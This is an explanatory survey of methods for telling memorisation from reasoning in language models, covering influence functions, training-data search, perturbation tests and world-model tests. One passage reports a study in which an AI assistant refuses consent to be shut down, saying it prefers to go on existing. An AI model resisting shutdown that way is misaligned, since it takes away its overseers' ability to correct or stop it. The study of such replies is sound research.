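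## Can an answer be traced to the training texts it depends on?

The tests for memorised text start from a document and check whether a model has stored it. Somebody judging an answer usually starts from the answer and does not know which training texts, if any, it depends on. In principle, they could remove a text from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. But training a large model even once is very expensive, so most researchers either estimate what retraining would show or search the training data for signs of where the answer came from.

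### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, did the retraining with small models. They define the counterfactual memorisation of a document *x* as

mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

To measure accuracy, a program gives the model the true text up to each point and checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the token that comes next.

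Suppose models trained with a report of a village council meeting predict 95 per cent of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 30 per cent. The score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so most of the accuracy depends on having seen that report. For a stock-market notice written from a template, the figures might be 95 and 93 per cent. The score is then only 0.02, because the training data still contains hundreds of similar notices without it. Testing only the finished model would not reveal this difference, because it predicts both texts equally well.

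Two training runs differ by chance even on the same data, so a reliable comparison needs many models. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and not in that of the other 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document in a collection. In a collection of news articles, unusual material such as tables, text in several languages and text in capital letters scored highest. One report in capitals scored 0.65, while two templated notices about share options scored 0.036.

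Among articles with near-copies in the collection, scores tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. In extraction tests, by contrast, models recite text more readily when it is repeated in the training data. If the training data contains a thousand copies of the Gettysburg Address, removing one will change almost nothing, so its score will be close to zero even if the model can recite the whole speech. A low score therefore shows that the model does not depend on that particular document, but the model may still be reciting text it learned from other copies.

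Zhang and colleagues also used the same 400 models to measure how much training on document *x* improved accuracy on a different document *x*′. For most news articles held back from training, no single training document made a noticeable difference. The largest effects came from near-duplicates, such as a Reuters story that appeared at two web addresses (0.378). The effect between two differently worded reports of the same turkey recall was only 0.036.

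These models had about 112 million parameters and were trained on the same data 60 times, which encourages memorisation, so the figures are weak evidence about a large model. The definition is still in use, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it and proposes a measure that takes less compute.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

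*Influence functions*, which come from statistics, estimate how a finished model would change if one training document counted for slightly more. For a training document *z* and a particular reply, the estimate is

influence(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is its error on the document, and *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reply. Reading from right to left, ∇L(*z*, θ) lists how the error on the document changes as each parameter changes, which shows how training on the document would shift them. H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the parameters move. Its inverse makes the estimated shift large in directions that would barely affect the model's predictions of the other training texts and small in directions that would worsen them. ∇*f*(θ) then converts the shift in parameters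 into a change in the reply's log probability.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to calculate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied the method to models of this size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Their approximation treats the layers of the network as independent and ignores some of the parameters in each. They wanted to know whether a model's plea not to be switched off repeats passages from its training data or builds on a world model.

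In one example, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to go on existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. Another, about Israeli coalition politics, contained the words "continue existing".

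For the model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential texts shared few words with the exchange but resembled it in theme. The top text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Others described a man close to death in a desert and an argument between the parts of a chronically ill person's body.

So the larger model does not seem to have recited its refusal from its training text. But a resemblance in theme is weak evidence that the model represented its own situation, because a writer can imitate stories about machines that want to live without being such a machine. Grosse and colleagues favour imitation over sophisticated planning as the explanation for such role-playing replies.

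They also checked that the method could detect recitation. For six famous passages that the assistant could complete, the most influential texts always contained the passage. But the size of the score did not reliably indicate copying. The top text scored 0.452 for the Gettysburg Address and only 0.009 for the opening of *Anna Karenina*, although both contained the exact words. For a reply in which an assistant declined to trade safety for helpfulness, a text on a related subject scored 0.126. Scores depend on the length of the reply, and the influence of a famous sentence may be split among its many copies. The ranking can help a reader find a likely source, but no cutoff score separates copied replies from others.

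Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of a copied sentence in the assistant's ordinary replies, and no reply in which a single training text dominated. But they searched only part of the training data, and they calculated influence for the model as it was before its final training as an assistant. The formula also describes small changes to a finished model, so it would probably miss the effect of a text whose removal would have led the network to develop a different internal method.

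One of their experiments used an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Texts that gave the office before the name strongly influenced how the model completed that sentence. Texts that gave the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no further difference. The model had apparently not learned from the reversed texts that Pfaff held the office. This looks more like learning which words follow which than recording a fact about Astrobia.

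### Facts and procedures

Recalling a fact and solving a math problem may depend on different kinds of training text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple math questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

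They searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero.

The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often explained a method instead. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁). Documents that gave this procedure as a formula or code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers were different. This pattern was mostly absent for questions that looked similar but needed no calculation. Ruis and colleagues conclude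 that the models applied procedural knowledge drawn from many documents rather than retrieving answers.

Ranking a model's entire training data for one question would take about as much computing as training the model, so the researchers used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. They acknowledge that the answers might be in rare, highly influential documents outside the sample. But for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained steps of the answer, and none of those documents ranked in the top 500. This is good evidence against that possibility for arithmetic, but weaker evidence for slopes and equations, where they found only three such steps.

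*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the same idea by changing the training itself. Models trained on abstract, structured data before any ordinary text later learned better from language, code and mathematics. They must therefore have learned something from the abstract data that was useful for material it did not contain.

We would expect a model that reasons to depend on many texts that teach a procedure, but a model with a poor version of the procedure could depend on them too. The network that adds column by column and never carries would also have learned from many worked sums, few of which contain the sum it is given. Influence scores can be evidence that a model did not look up its answer, but they do not show that its method is sound.

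### Do the estimates find the right texts?

Neither Grosse and colleagues nor Ruis and colleagues could retrain their large models to check the rankings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran such a check on much smaller models, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property, such as the use of "himself" or "herself" to refer back to somebody, and trained a second model on the rest. They then picked out test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not. If influence functions work, they should rank the removed sentences high for these test sentences.

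| Sentences removed from training | Removed sentences among the ten ranked highest | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Questions such as "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative, such as "anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" and similar | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Sentences that link two names in a fact, general collection | Up to 35% | Lower |
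| Sentences that link two names in a fact, Wikipedia | Up to 26% | Lower |

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were loosely relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" might well help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". The results for facts are more worrying because, for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

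The percentages in the table also somewhat overstate how well the method would work on a real answer. The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence than an incorrect version of it, and someone investigating a real answer has no incorrect version to compare. Without that comparison, the rankings for "himself" and "anymore" were not much use.

Even retraining the Wikipedia model did not trace most of its correct factual answers to a small set of training sentences. The model first gave correct answers for 20.5 per cent of 3,221 facts that its training data supported, or about 660. After the researchers removed the sentences linking the names and retrained the model, it got 261 of these wrong but still answered about 400 correctly. The filter may have missed some sentences that used other names for the same things. The model may also have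 relied on related facts, or on which answers are generally common.

These checks take a lot of computing even for small models. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another test of influence functions on grammar, took about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time. At larger scales, some developers have given up on estimating the effect of removing texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the Hessian calculation intractable for its model and instead retrieves the training passages that seem closest in meaning to the output. This can find related texts, but it does not estimate whether the output would have differed without them.

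*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a newer method that may need less computation. The method adjusts the model in two opposite directions and looks for the training texts on which the two versions' errors differ most. The paper reports strong agreement with results from models retrained from scratch.

The answer can currently depend on the method used, which matters if it is used to decide payments or blame. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken rankings could lead to unfair payments to authors or the removal of the wrong data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and present the one that supports their claim.

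### Counting related phrases

Another approach leaves the model's parameters alone and compares its answers with counts from the training data. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, look for phrases in a question and its correct answer that are related in meaning, then count the training documents in which both appear. The estimated probability of the answer phrase, given the question phrase, is

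P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / documents with the question phrase

If a question phrase occurs in 2,000 documents and 500 of them also contain the answer phrase, the estimate is 0.25. Wang and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the language model gives to the same answer phrases. A correlation of 1 means the estimates and the probabilities put the phrases in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The researchers call a high correlation *distributional memorisation*.

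In tests on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, the correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. It was weaker for a broad set of exam questions, especially those that needed reasoning. There was no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The result for trivia makes sense, but the result for mathematics is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. Wang and colleagues treat a lack of correlation with the training data as generalisation, and conclude that generalisation drives improvement on GSM8K. Yet the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of these problems. A model that answered at random would also show no correlation, so a lack of correlation does not by itself show that a model generalises.

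A high correlation is also ambiguous, because well-known facts appear in many documents and could be easier for a model for other reasons, such as having learned more about the people and places involved. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rough estimate of influence, using 50 documents for each test question. Documents containing both phrases had more influence than documents containing only the answer phrase. This supports a causal link, though the sample was very small.

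### Searching for the words of the answer

A simpler measure is the share of an output that appears word for word in a large collection of text. *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses a version called the Creativity Index. For each length from 5 to 12 words, it calculates the proportion of words in the output that do not belong to any matching run of at least that length, then averages the results.

Suppose a 100-word reply contains one run of eight words that also appears in the collection. For minimum match lengths of 5 to 8 words, the proportion of unmatched words is 0.92. For minimum lengths of 9 to 12, it is 1, because the run is too short to count. The index is the average over all eight lengths, (4 × 0.92 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 0.96.

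Searches of this kind are now practical at very large scale. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) matched texts against about 1.4 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for a model's output in its full training data, which contains trillions of tokens.

People outside the company cannot search the training data of most commercial models. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) used the public web as a substitute and examined replies to ordinary requests. In the most extreme cases, nearly all of a reply matched existing web pages, often because it combined pieces of several. The models also produced moderately long matching strings more often than human writers did. This study is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the stitching that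 Bender and colleagues described, but a match on the web does not prove that the page was in the training data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) limits its main study to models with known training data, on the grounds that the measurement is accurate only for those.

Even with the right data, a match shows only that the words occur in it. They may be a common phrase, so a matched comparison with unseen texts is still necessary. A search can also miss copied text if a few words have been changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace's method on computer code with renamed variables. The method did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match.

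The absence of a match is also weak evidence of thought. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) points out that phrases missing from the training data indicate unusual wording, but not necessarily new ideas. A model can also produce an answer found nowhere in its training data by using a shortcut, such as adding numbers without carrying.

### Scoring written reasoning one token at a time

Language models often write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, and one wrong token can make the rest wrong. A single score for the whole answer would hide where the error began. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore score each token separately in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, using a method they call STIM.

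At each point in the text, STIM takes the 20 tokens that the model considers most probable and checks whether the more probable ones are also more common in similar contexts in the training data. The local score, for example, is

local score = ρ(probabilities of the 20 tokens, counts of the 20 tokens after the same preceding words)

where ρ is again a rank correlation. A long-range score uses counts of how often each token appears together with the most important words of the question. A mid-range score does the same with words from the part of the answer already written.

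In one test, a model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The 5 had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training data, so the model may have continued a familiar phrase without counting the fruit.

Across four kinds of task, the local score was the highest of the three for between 44 and 67 per cent of wrong tokens. One of the three scores has to be the highest for every token, even if all of them are low, so these figures do not show that memorisation caused that share of the errors. A better test is whether the tokens with high scores tend to be the wrong ones. In reasoning steps that contained an error, the token with the highest score was wrong 31.2 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for a token chosen at random.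 This is better than chance, but the method still picks a correct token more than two thirds of the time. The test also relies on another language model, GPT-4o, to identify the wrong tokens.

STIM needs a model that can solve problems in steps and whose training data is public and indexed for search. In 2025, its developers knew of only two families of models with such data, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia was too weak at mathematics to be useful.

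The link between scores and errors also depended on how familiar the problem was. When the researchers used rarer numbers or unusual versions of a task, wrong steps had higher scores than correct ones. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher scores, because the common continuation was often the right one. After "15 − 3 =", for example, a model that calculates and a model that repeats a familiar string will both write 12.

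## Do altered and unsolved problems separate recall from reasoning?

Changing a problem can often show whether a model calculated its answer or repeated familiar text. In a *perturbation test*, a researcher takes a problem that a model can solve, changes a detail so that the right answer changes too, and checks whether the model gives the new answer, as it should if it calculated the original one.

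Addition in base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten, so 57 + 38 is 106. In the right-hand column, 7 + 8 makes one nine with 6 left over, and in the next column, 5 + 3 plus the carried 1 makes exactly one nine. A model that only recalls 57 + 38 = 95 from ordinary arithmetic will write 95, which isn't a number in base nine because base nine has no digit 9. The choice of sum matters because 52 + 34 is 86 in both bases, so a right answer to it wouldn't show which base the model had used.

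A model can also pass by using a shortcut, such as adding without carrying. The tester has to find a change that makes the suspected shortcut fail. Similarly, someone testing a route-finding model might close a road to see whether the model finds a detour.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and gave both versions to GPT-4 and three other models. The changed tasks included adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, working with a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did worse under the changed rules on almost every task, and their accuracy in arithmetic sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They still did better than chance on most of the changed tasks.

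A model might fail such a test only because it misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question about each changed rule, such as which number follows a given number in base nine. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly, so it had understood the rules but could not apply them reliably.

Changing a rule may also make a task harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit, and that finding a note of a tune in an unfamiliar key may take two steps, recalling it in the usual key and then shifting it. But familiarity seems to explain the arithmetic results better than difficulty does. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap without closing it.

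People would probably do badly at base-nine addition too, at least at first. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could manage it with enough time. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment on people's mistakes in everyday reasoning, with questions such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali after Ali faces it and then turns right. When the researchers repeated the questions that people had got wrong, the second answers were moderately consistent with the first. This means some human errors are more than momentary slips. A wrong answer to an altered problem therefore can't by itself establish that a person or a model was reciting.

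The specific wrong answer can be more informative. A model that writes 95 for the base-nine sum has probably defaulted to base ten, while one that writes 107 seems to have used the right method but made a mistake.

Later models still lose accuracy on such tests, but by very different amounts. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. When the questions contained rules that contradicted what the models had learned, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent and the smaller model's from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. *A2RBench* (2026) changed the symbols used in abstract puzzles. GPT-5 lost 17.7 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro only 4.6, although their overall scores on the benchmark were similar (39.0 and 40.9 per cent). Both models date from 2025, so these drops may not hold for the strongest models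 now.

### New numbers in old word problems

A simpler kind of perturbation changes only the names and numbers in a problem and keeps the rules the same. These changes are useful when test questions may have leaked into the training data. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where popular tests are easy to find, often with the answers. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of the problems in a test and has memorised the answers to a randomly chosen fifth of them. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76 per cent on the original test, but should score 70 per cent on new versions of the same problems.

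In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems on which the Pythia models did poorly. They turned 100 of its questions into templates, made 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. Of these models, 21 were more accurate on the original questions than they were on average on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this might be because the original questions had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, however, the overall drop was negligible.

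Mirzadeh and colleagues also added details that make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 190, but the models o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 per cent for the worst affected. They concluded that language models imitate steps from their training data instead of reasoning. However, a pupil who assumes that every number in a school problem must be used might make the same mistake, so the error could also come from misunderstanding the question.

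The results for changed numbers are weaker than they first appeared. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85 per cent has a standard error of up to 3.6 percentage points, so a drop of a few points can easily be chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change.

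The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-ten logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, a total that rises by one when a number gains a digit. Adjusting for this total removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the difference also stopped being significant under all four other prompt formats they tried. A non-significant result from 100 questions does not prove that a model has memorised nothing, but the evidence no longer supports a general claim about language models. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the problems that contain irrelevant details.

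Training can improve performance on altered problems. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B solved 52.9 per cent of the GSM-Symbolic questions before further training, 70.7 per cent after training on worked solutions, and 79.6 per cent after training that focused on how the quantities in a problem relate. All the models in that comparison still did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on the original GSM8K. The GSM-Symbolic questions have been public since 2024, so they too can leak into training data.

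### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turns the perturbation test into a score. Its puzzles concern knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knaves." A knight would not call himself a knave, so Bob is a knave. His statement is therefore false, which makes Ann a knight. If Bob instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," then Bob is the knight and Ann is the knave. A program can generate such changes and the new answers.

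The score combines accuracy, the share of puzzles a model solves, with consistency, the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

This score is the share of all puzzles that the model solves in their original form but not after the change. Two hypothetical models, each tested on 100 puzzles, can have the same score for very different reasons.

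| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Consistency | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Solved before and after the change | 54 | 4 |
| Solved only before the change | 36 | 36 |
| Not solved in original form | 10 | 60 |
| Memorisation score | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Model A has a method that works on more than half the puzzles. When the puzzles were changed, it failed 40 per cent of those it had solved, whereas Model B failed 90 per cent of those it had solved. Both models score 0.36 despite this difference, so anyone reporting the score should give accuracy and consistency as well. A model that solves nothing scores zero, so a low score indicates reasoning only if accuracy is high, as Xie and colleagues warn.

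The score also counts ordinary unreliability as memorisation, which weakens its *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A model that has never seen any of the puzzles, and has an even chance of solving each version, would solve half the originals and then half of those again after the change. It would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without having memorised anything. Comparing scores on training puzzles with scores on matched unseen puzzles helps separate memorisation from unreliability. Xie and colleagues trained two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size and generally found higher scores on the training puzzles than on new ones. On training puzzles with eight characters, scores reached about 0.5.

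The score could rise during training even as the models became more consistent. If accuracy goes from 0.4 to 0.9 and consistency from 0.3 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.28 to 0.36. The models were learning to reason as they memorised. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o-mini solved 52 per cent of new puzzles of that size, up from almost none. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer was at least partly wrong, which memorising those answers could not explain.

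Results depend heavily on the kind of change made to the puzzles. When Xie and colleagues reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost every puzzle wrong, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. The logic was no harder than before, so the models may have failed to override that association, which is a different weakness from having memorised particular puzzles.

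### Editing one number in eleven languages

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used altered problems to investigate answers that models give without showing their working. They tested three versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to write out its reasoning, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The models could solve some of these problems with no written steps, either by calculating internally or by remembering the answer.

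For each model and language, the researchers took the problems the model had solved in this way at least once in ten attempts and changed one number in each. Without written reasoning, the models still gave the old answer to about 30 per cent of the edited problems in most languages, with a range of 27 to 52 per cent. When the models could write out their reasoning, the share fell to between 12 and 32 per cent. For the largest model in English, it fell from 32 to 20 per cent.

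These figures probably exaggerate how much the models had memorised. A check found that about 10 per cent of the edits had left the right answer unchanged, so some of the "old" answers were correct. The researchers also scored the models over ten attempts. If one repetition of the old answer was enough to count, a model that gave it in only 3.5 per cent of attempts would reach 30 per cent. But the measure does not record whether the new answer was right, so a model that did not repeat the old answer may still have been wrong.

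The researchers also reworded the problems without changing the numbers or the answer. Without written reasoning, accuracy was mostly above 70 per cent, and for the largest model it ranged from 76 per cent in Telugu to 91 per cent in Chinese. With written reasoning, that model reached 99 per cent in English. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence of real reasoning, but it rules out only recall that depends on the exact wording, because a model may well recall a memorised answer when the question is reworded. Changing the numbers is the better test, and those results suggest that the models mostly recalculated answers but sometimes recalled them.

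### Right once and right every time

Inconsistent answers can have causes other than memorisation, and a recent test gives an idea of how common these other causes are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 new prompts that most people would find simple, in groups of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

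The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to get every version in a group right on repeated tries. Rare, random errors could cause much of a fall like this, whether or not a model has memorised anything. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent tries all right only 88.5 per cent of the time.

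Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A model that misreads a picture will give a wrong answer even if its reasoning is sound.

Kelly and colleagues also deliberately made the test hard for language models by keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. The error rates therefore do not represent easy questions in general. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over six months and invites the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong. To limit leaks, Google has published only about a fifth of the prompts.

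Average accuracy can also hide whether a model lacks an ability or has one that it uses unreliably. Telling these apart takes repeated attempts at each problem. Suppose two models each get half of all attempts right. The first always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the others, while the second has an even chance on every problem. After 32 attempts at each problem, the first has still solved only half of them, but the second has solved nearly all of them at least once. A model that sometimes solves a problem has a method for it, even if it uses the method unreliably. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) gave eight open models 32 attempts at each of a set of arithmetic problems in base 7 and base 10. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they eventually solved.

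### Problems nobody had solved

Altered problems still closely resemble problems in the training data. Solving an open problem is stronger evidence against recall, because there was no existing solution for the model to repeat. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s.

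The question concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, the full formula for each combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in only a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

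This rules out retrieval of an existing proof but doesn't show how the models found theirs. They may have used internal representations of the mathematical objects, combined known techniques in a new way, or tried a very large number of steps and discarded those that failed. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not where its ideas came from. We also can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many other problems the same systems tried and failed to solve.

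Checking each step can make a very unreliable system useful. In their paper on intermediate results, Liu and colleagues work through a hypothetical task with 100 steps, in which half of all attempts at a step fail a check and at most 0.02 per cent of those that pass are wrong. With up to 12 attempts at each step, the whole task succeeds more than 95 per cent of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Without checks, and with an even chance of getting each step right, all 100 steps would be right about once in 10³⁰ runs. A long correct proof is therefore weaker evidence that a model reasons reliably on its own if the model had a good checker.

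Models do worse on research that lacks such a clear test of success. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

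Epoch AI's result is compatible with the new proofs. Human researchers often reuse ideas without reciting a text, and a new theorem can follow from a new combination of old ideas. A proof checker can also lead a model to drop a bad first attempt, while an open-ended research task has no such check. To find out how much of the VP ≠ VNP proofs was new, mathematicians would have to compare them with the earlier literature step by step.

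## Can behaviour show that a model tracks the state of a world?

A model may answer an altered problem correctly without tracking the situation the problem describes. Researchers can check for tracking more directly in a game, map or puzzle with known rules, because they can work out the true state after every move and see whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

Proposing a legal next move, given the moves of a game so far, is an obvious test of whether a model tracks the game's state, but passing it is weak evidence that the model does. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a version of Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and nobody wins by getting four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is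 full.

A model could ignore the moves so far and give every column a probability of one in seven. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, so the share of possible states with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3 per cent. In those states, every move the model picks is legal, even though it has no information about the board.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible history. But a model that is almost perfect by this measure may still be far from recovering them, because many different states can allow the same next moves. A tester has to look several moves ahead to tell such states apart.

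### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues base their two tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation. The tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for how each move changes the state. In such a world, two sequences of moves that reach the same state must allow the same continuations. If they reach different states, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other.

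A counter sits on a line with positions 1 to 5. It starts at position 1 and moves one step left (L) or right (R) at a time, but cannot leave the line. The histories R and RLR both end at position 2, so a model that tracks the counter must allow the same continuations after both. The history RR ends at position 3. L and R are both legal from positions 2 and 3, so no single move distinguishes the two positions. The shortest continuation that distinguishes them is LL, which is legal from position 3 but would take the counter off the line from position 2.

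A model that allows every move after every history passes the same-state test, because it treats R and RLR alike, but it never tells positions 2 and 3 apart. A model that treats each history as a separate case may tell those positions apart but still fail the same-state test by allowing different continuations after R and RLR. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the state unless the model also scores well on the other.

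Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 per cent in their main results. In the same-state test, the model generates 30 continuations of one history in a pair, and the researchers check whether it also accepts them after the other history. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 if it rejects any.

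The different-state test produces two scores:

recall = true differences the model finds / all true differences

precision = true differences the model finds / all differences the model makes

On the line, for example, three continuations of up to four moves are legal from position 3 but leave the line at their last step from position 2: LL, LRLL and RLLL. If a model separates the two positions on LL but misses the other two continuations, its recall is 1/3. If it also rejects RRL after one history and accepts it after the other, although RRL is legal from both positions, its precision is 1/2.

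### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks that give directions in Manhattan. They trained the networks only on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They did not give the networks the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

The first network trained on 120 million tokens of shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The second trained on 1.7 billion tokens of routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitated traffic. The third trained on 4.7 billion tokens of random walks from one intersection to the next.

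The researchers then asked for directions between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The networks also did well on the usual tests of a world model, but much worse on the new ones.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Same-state score | Different-state precision | Different-state recall |
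|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

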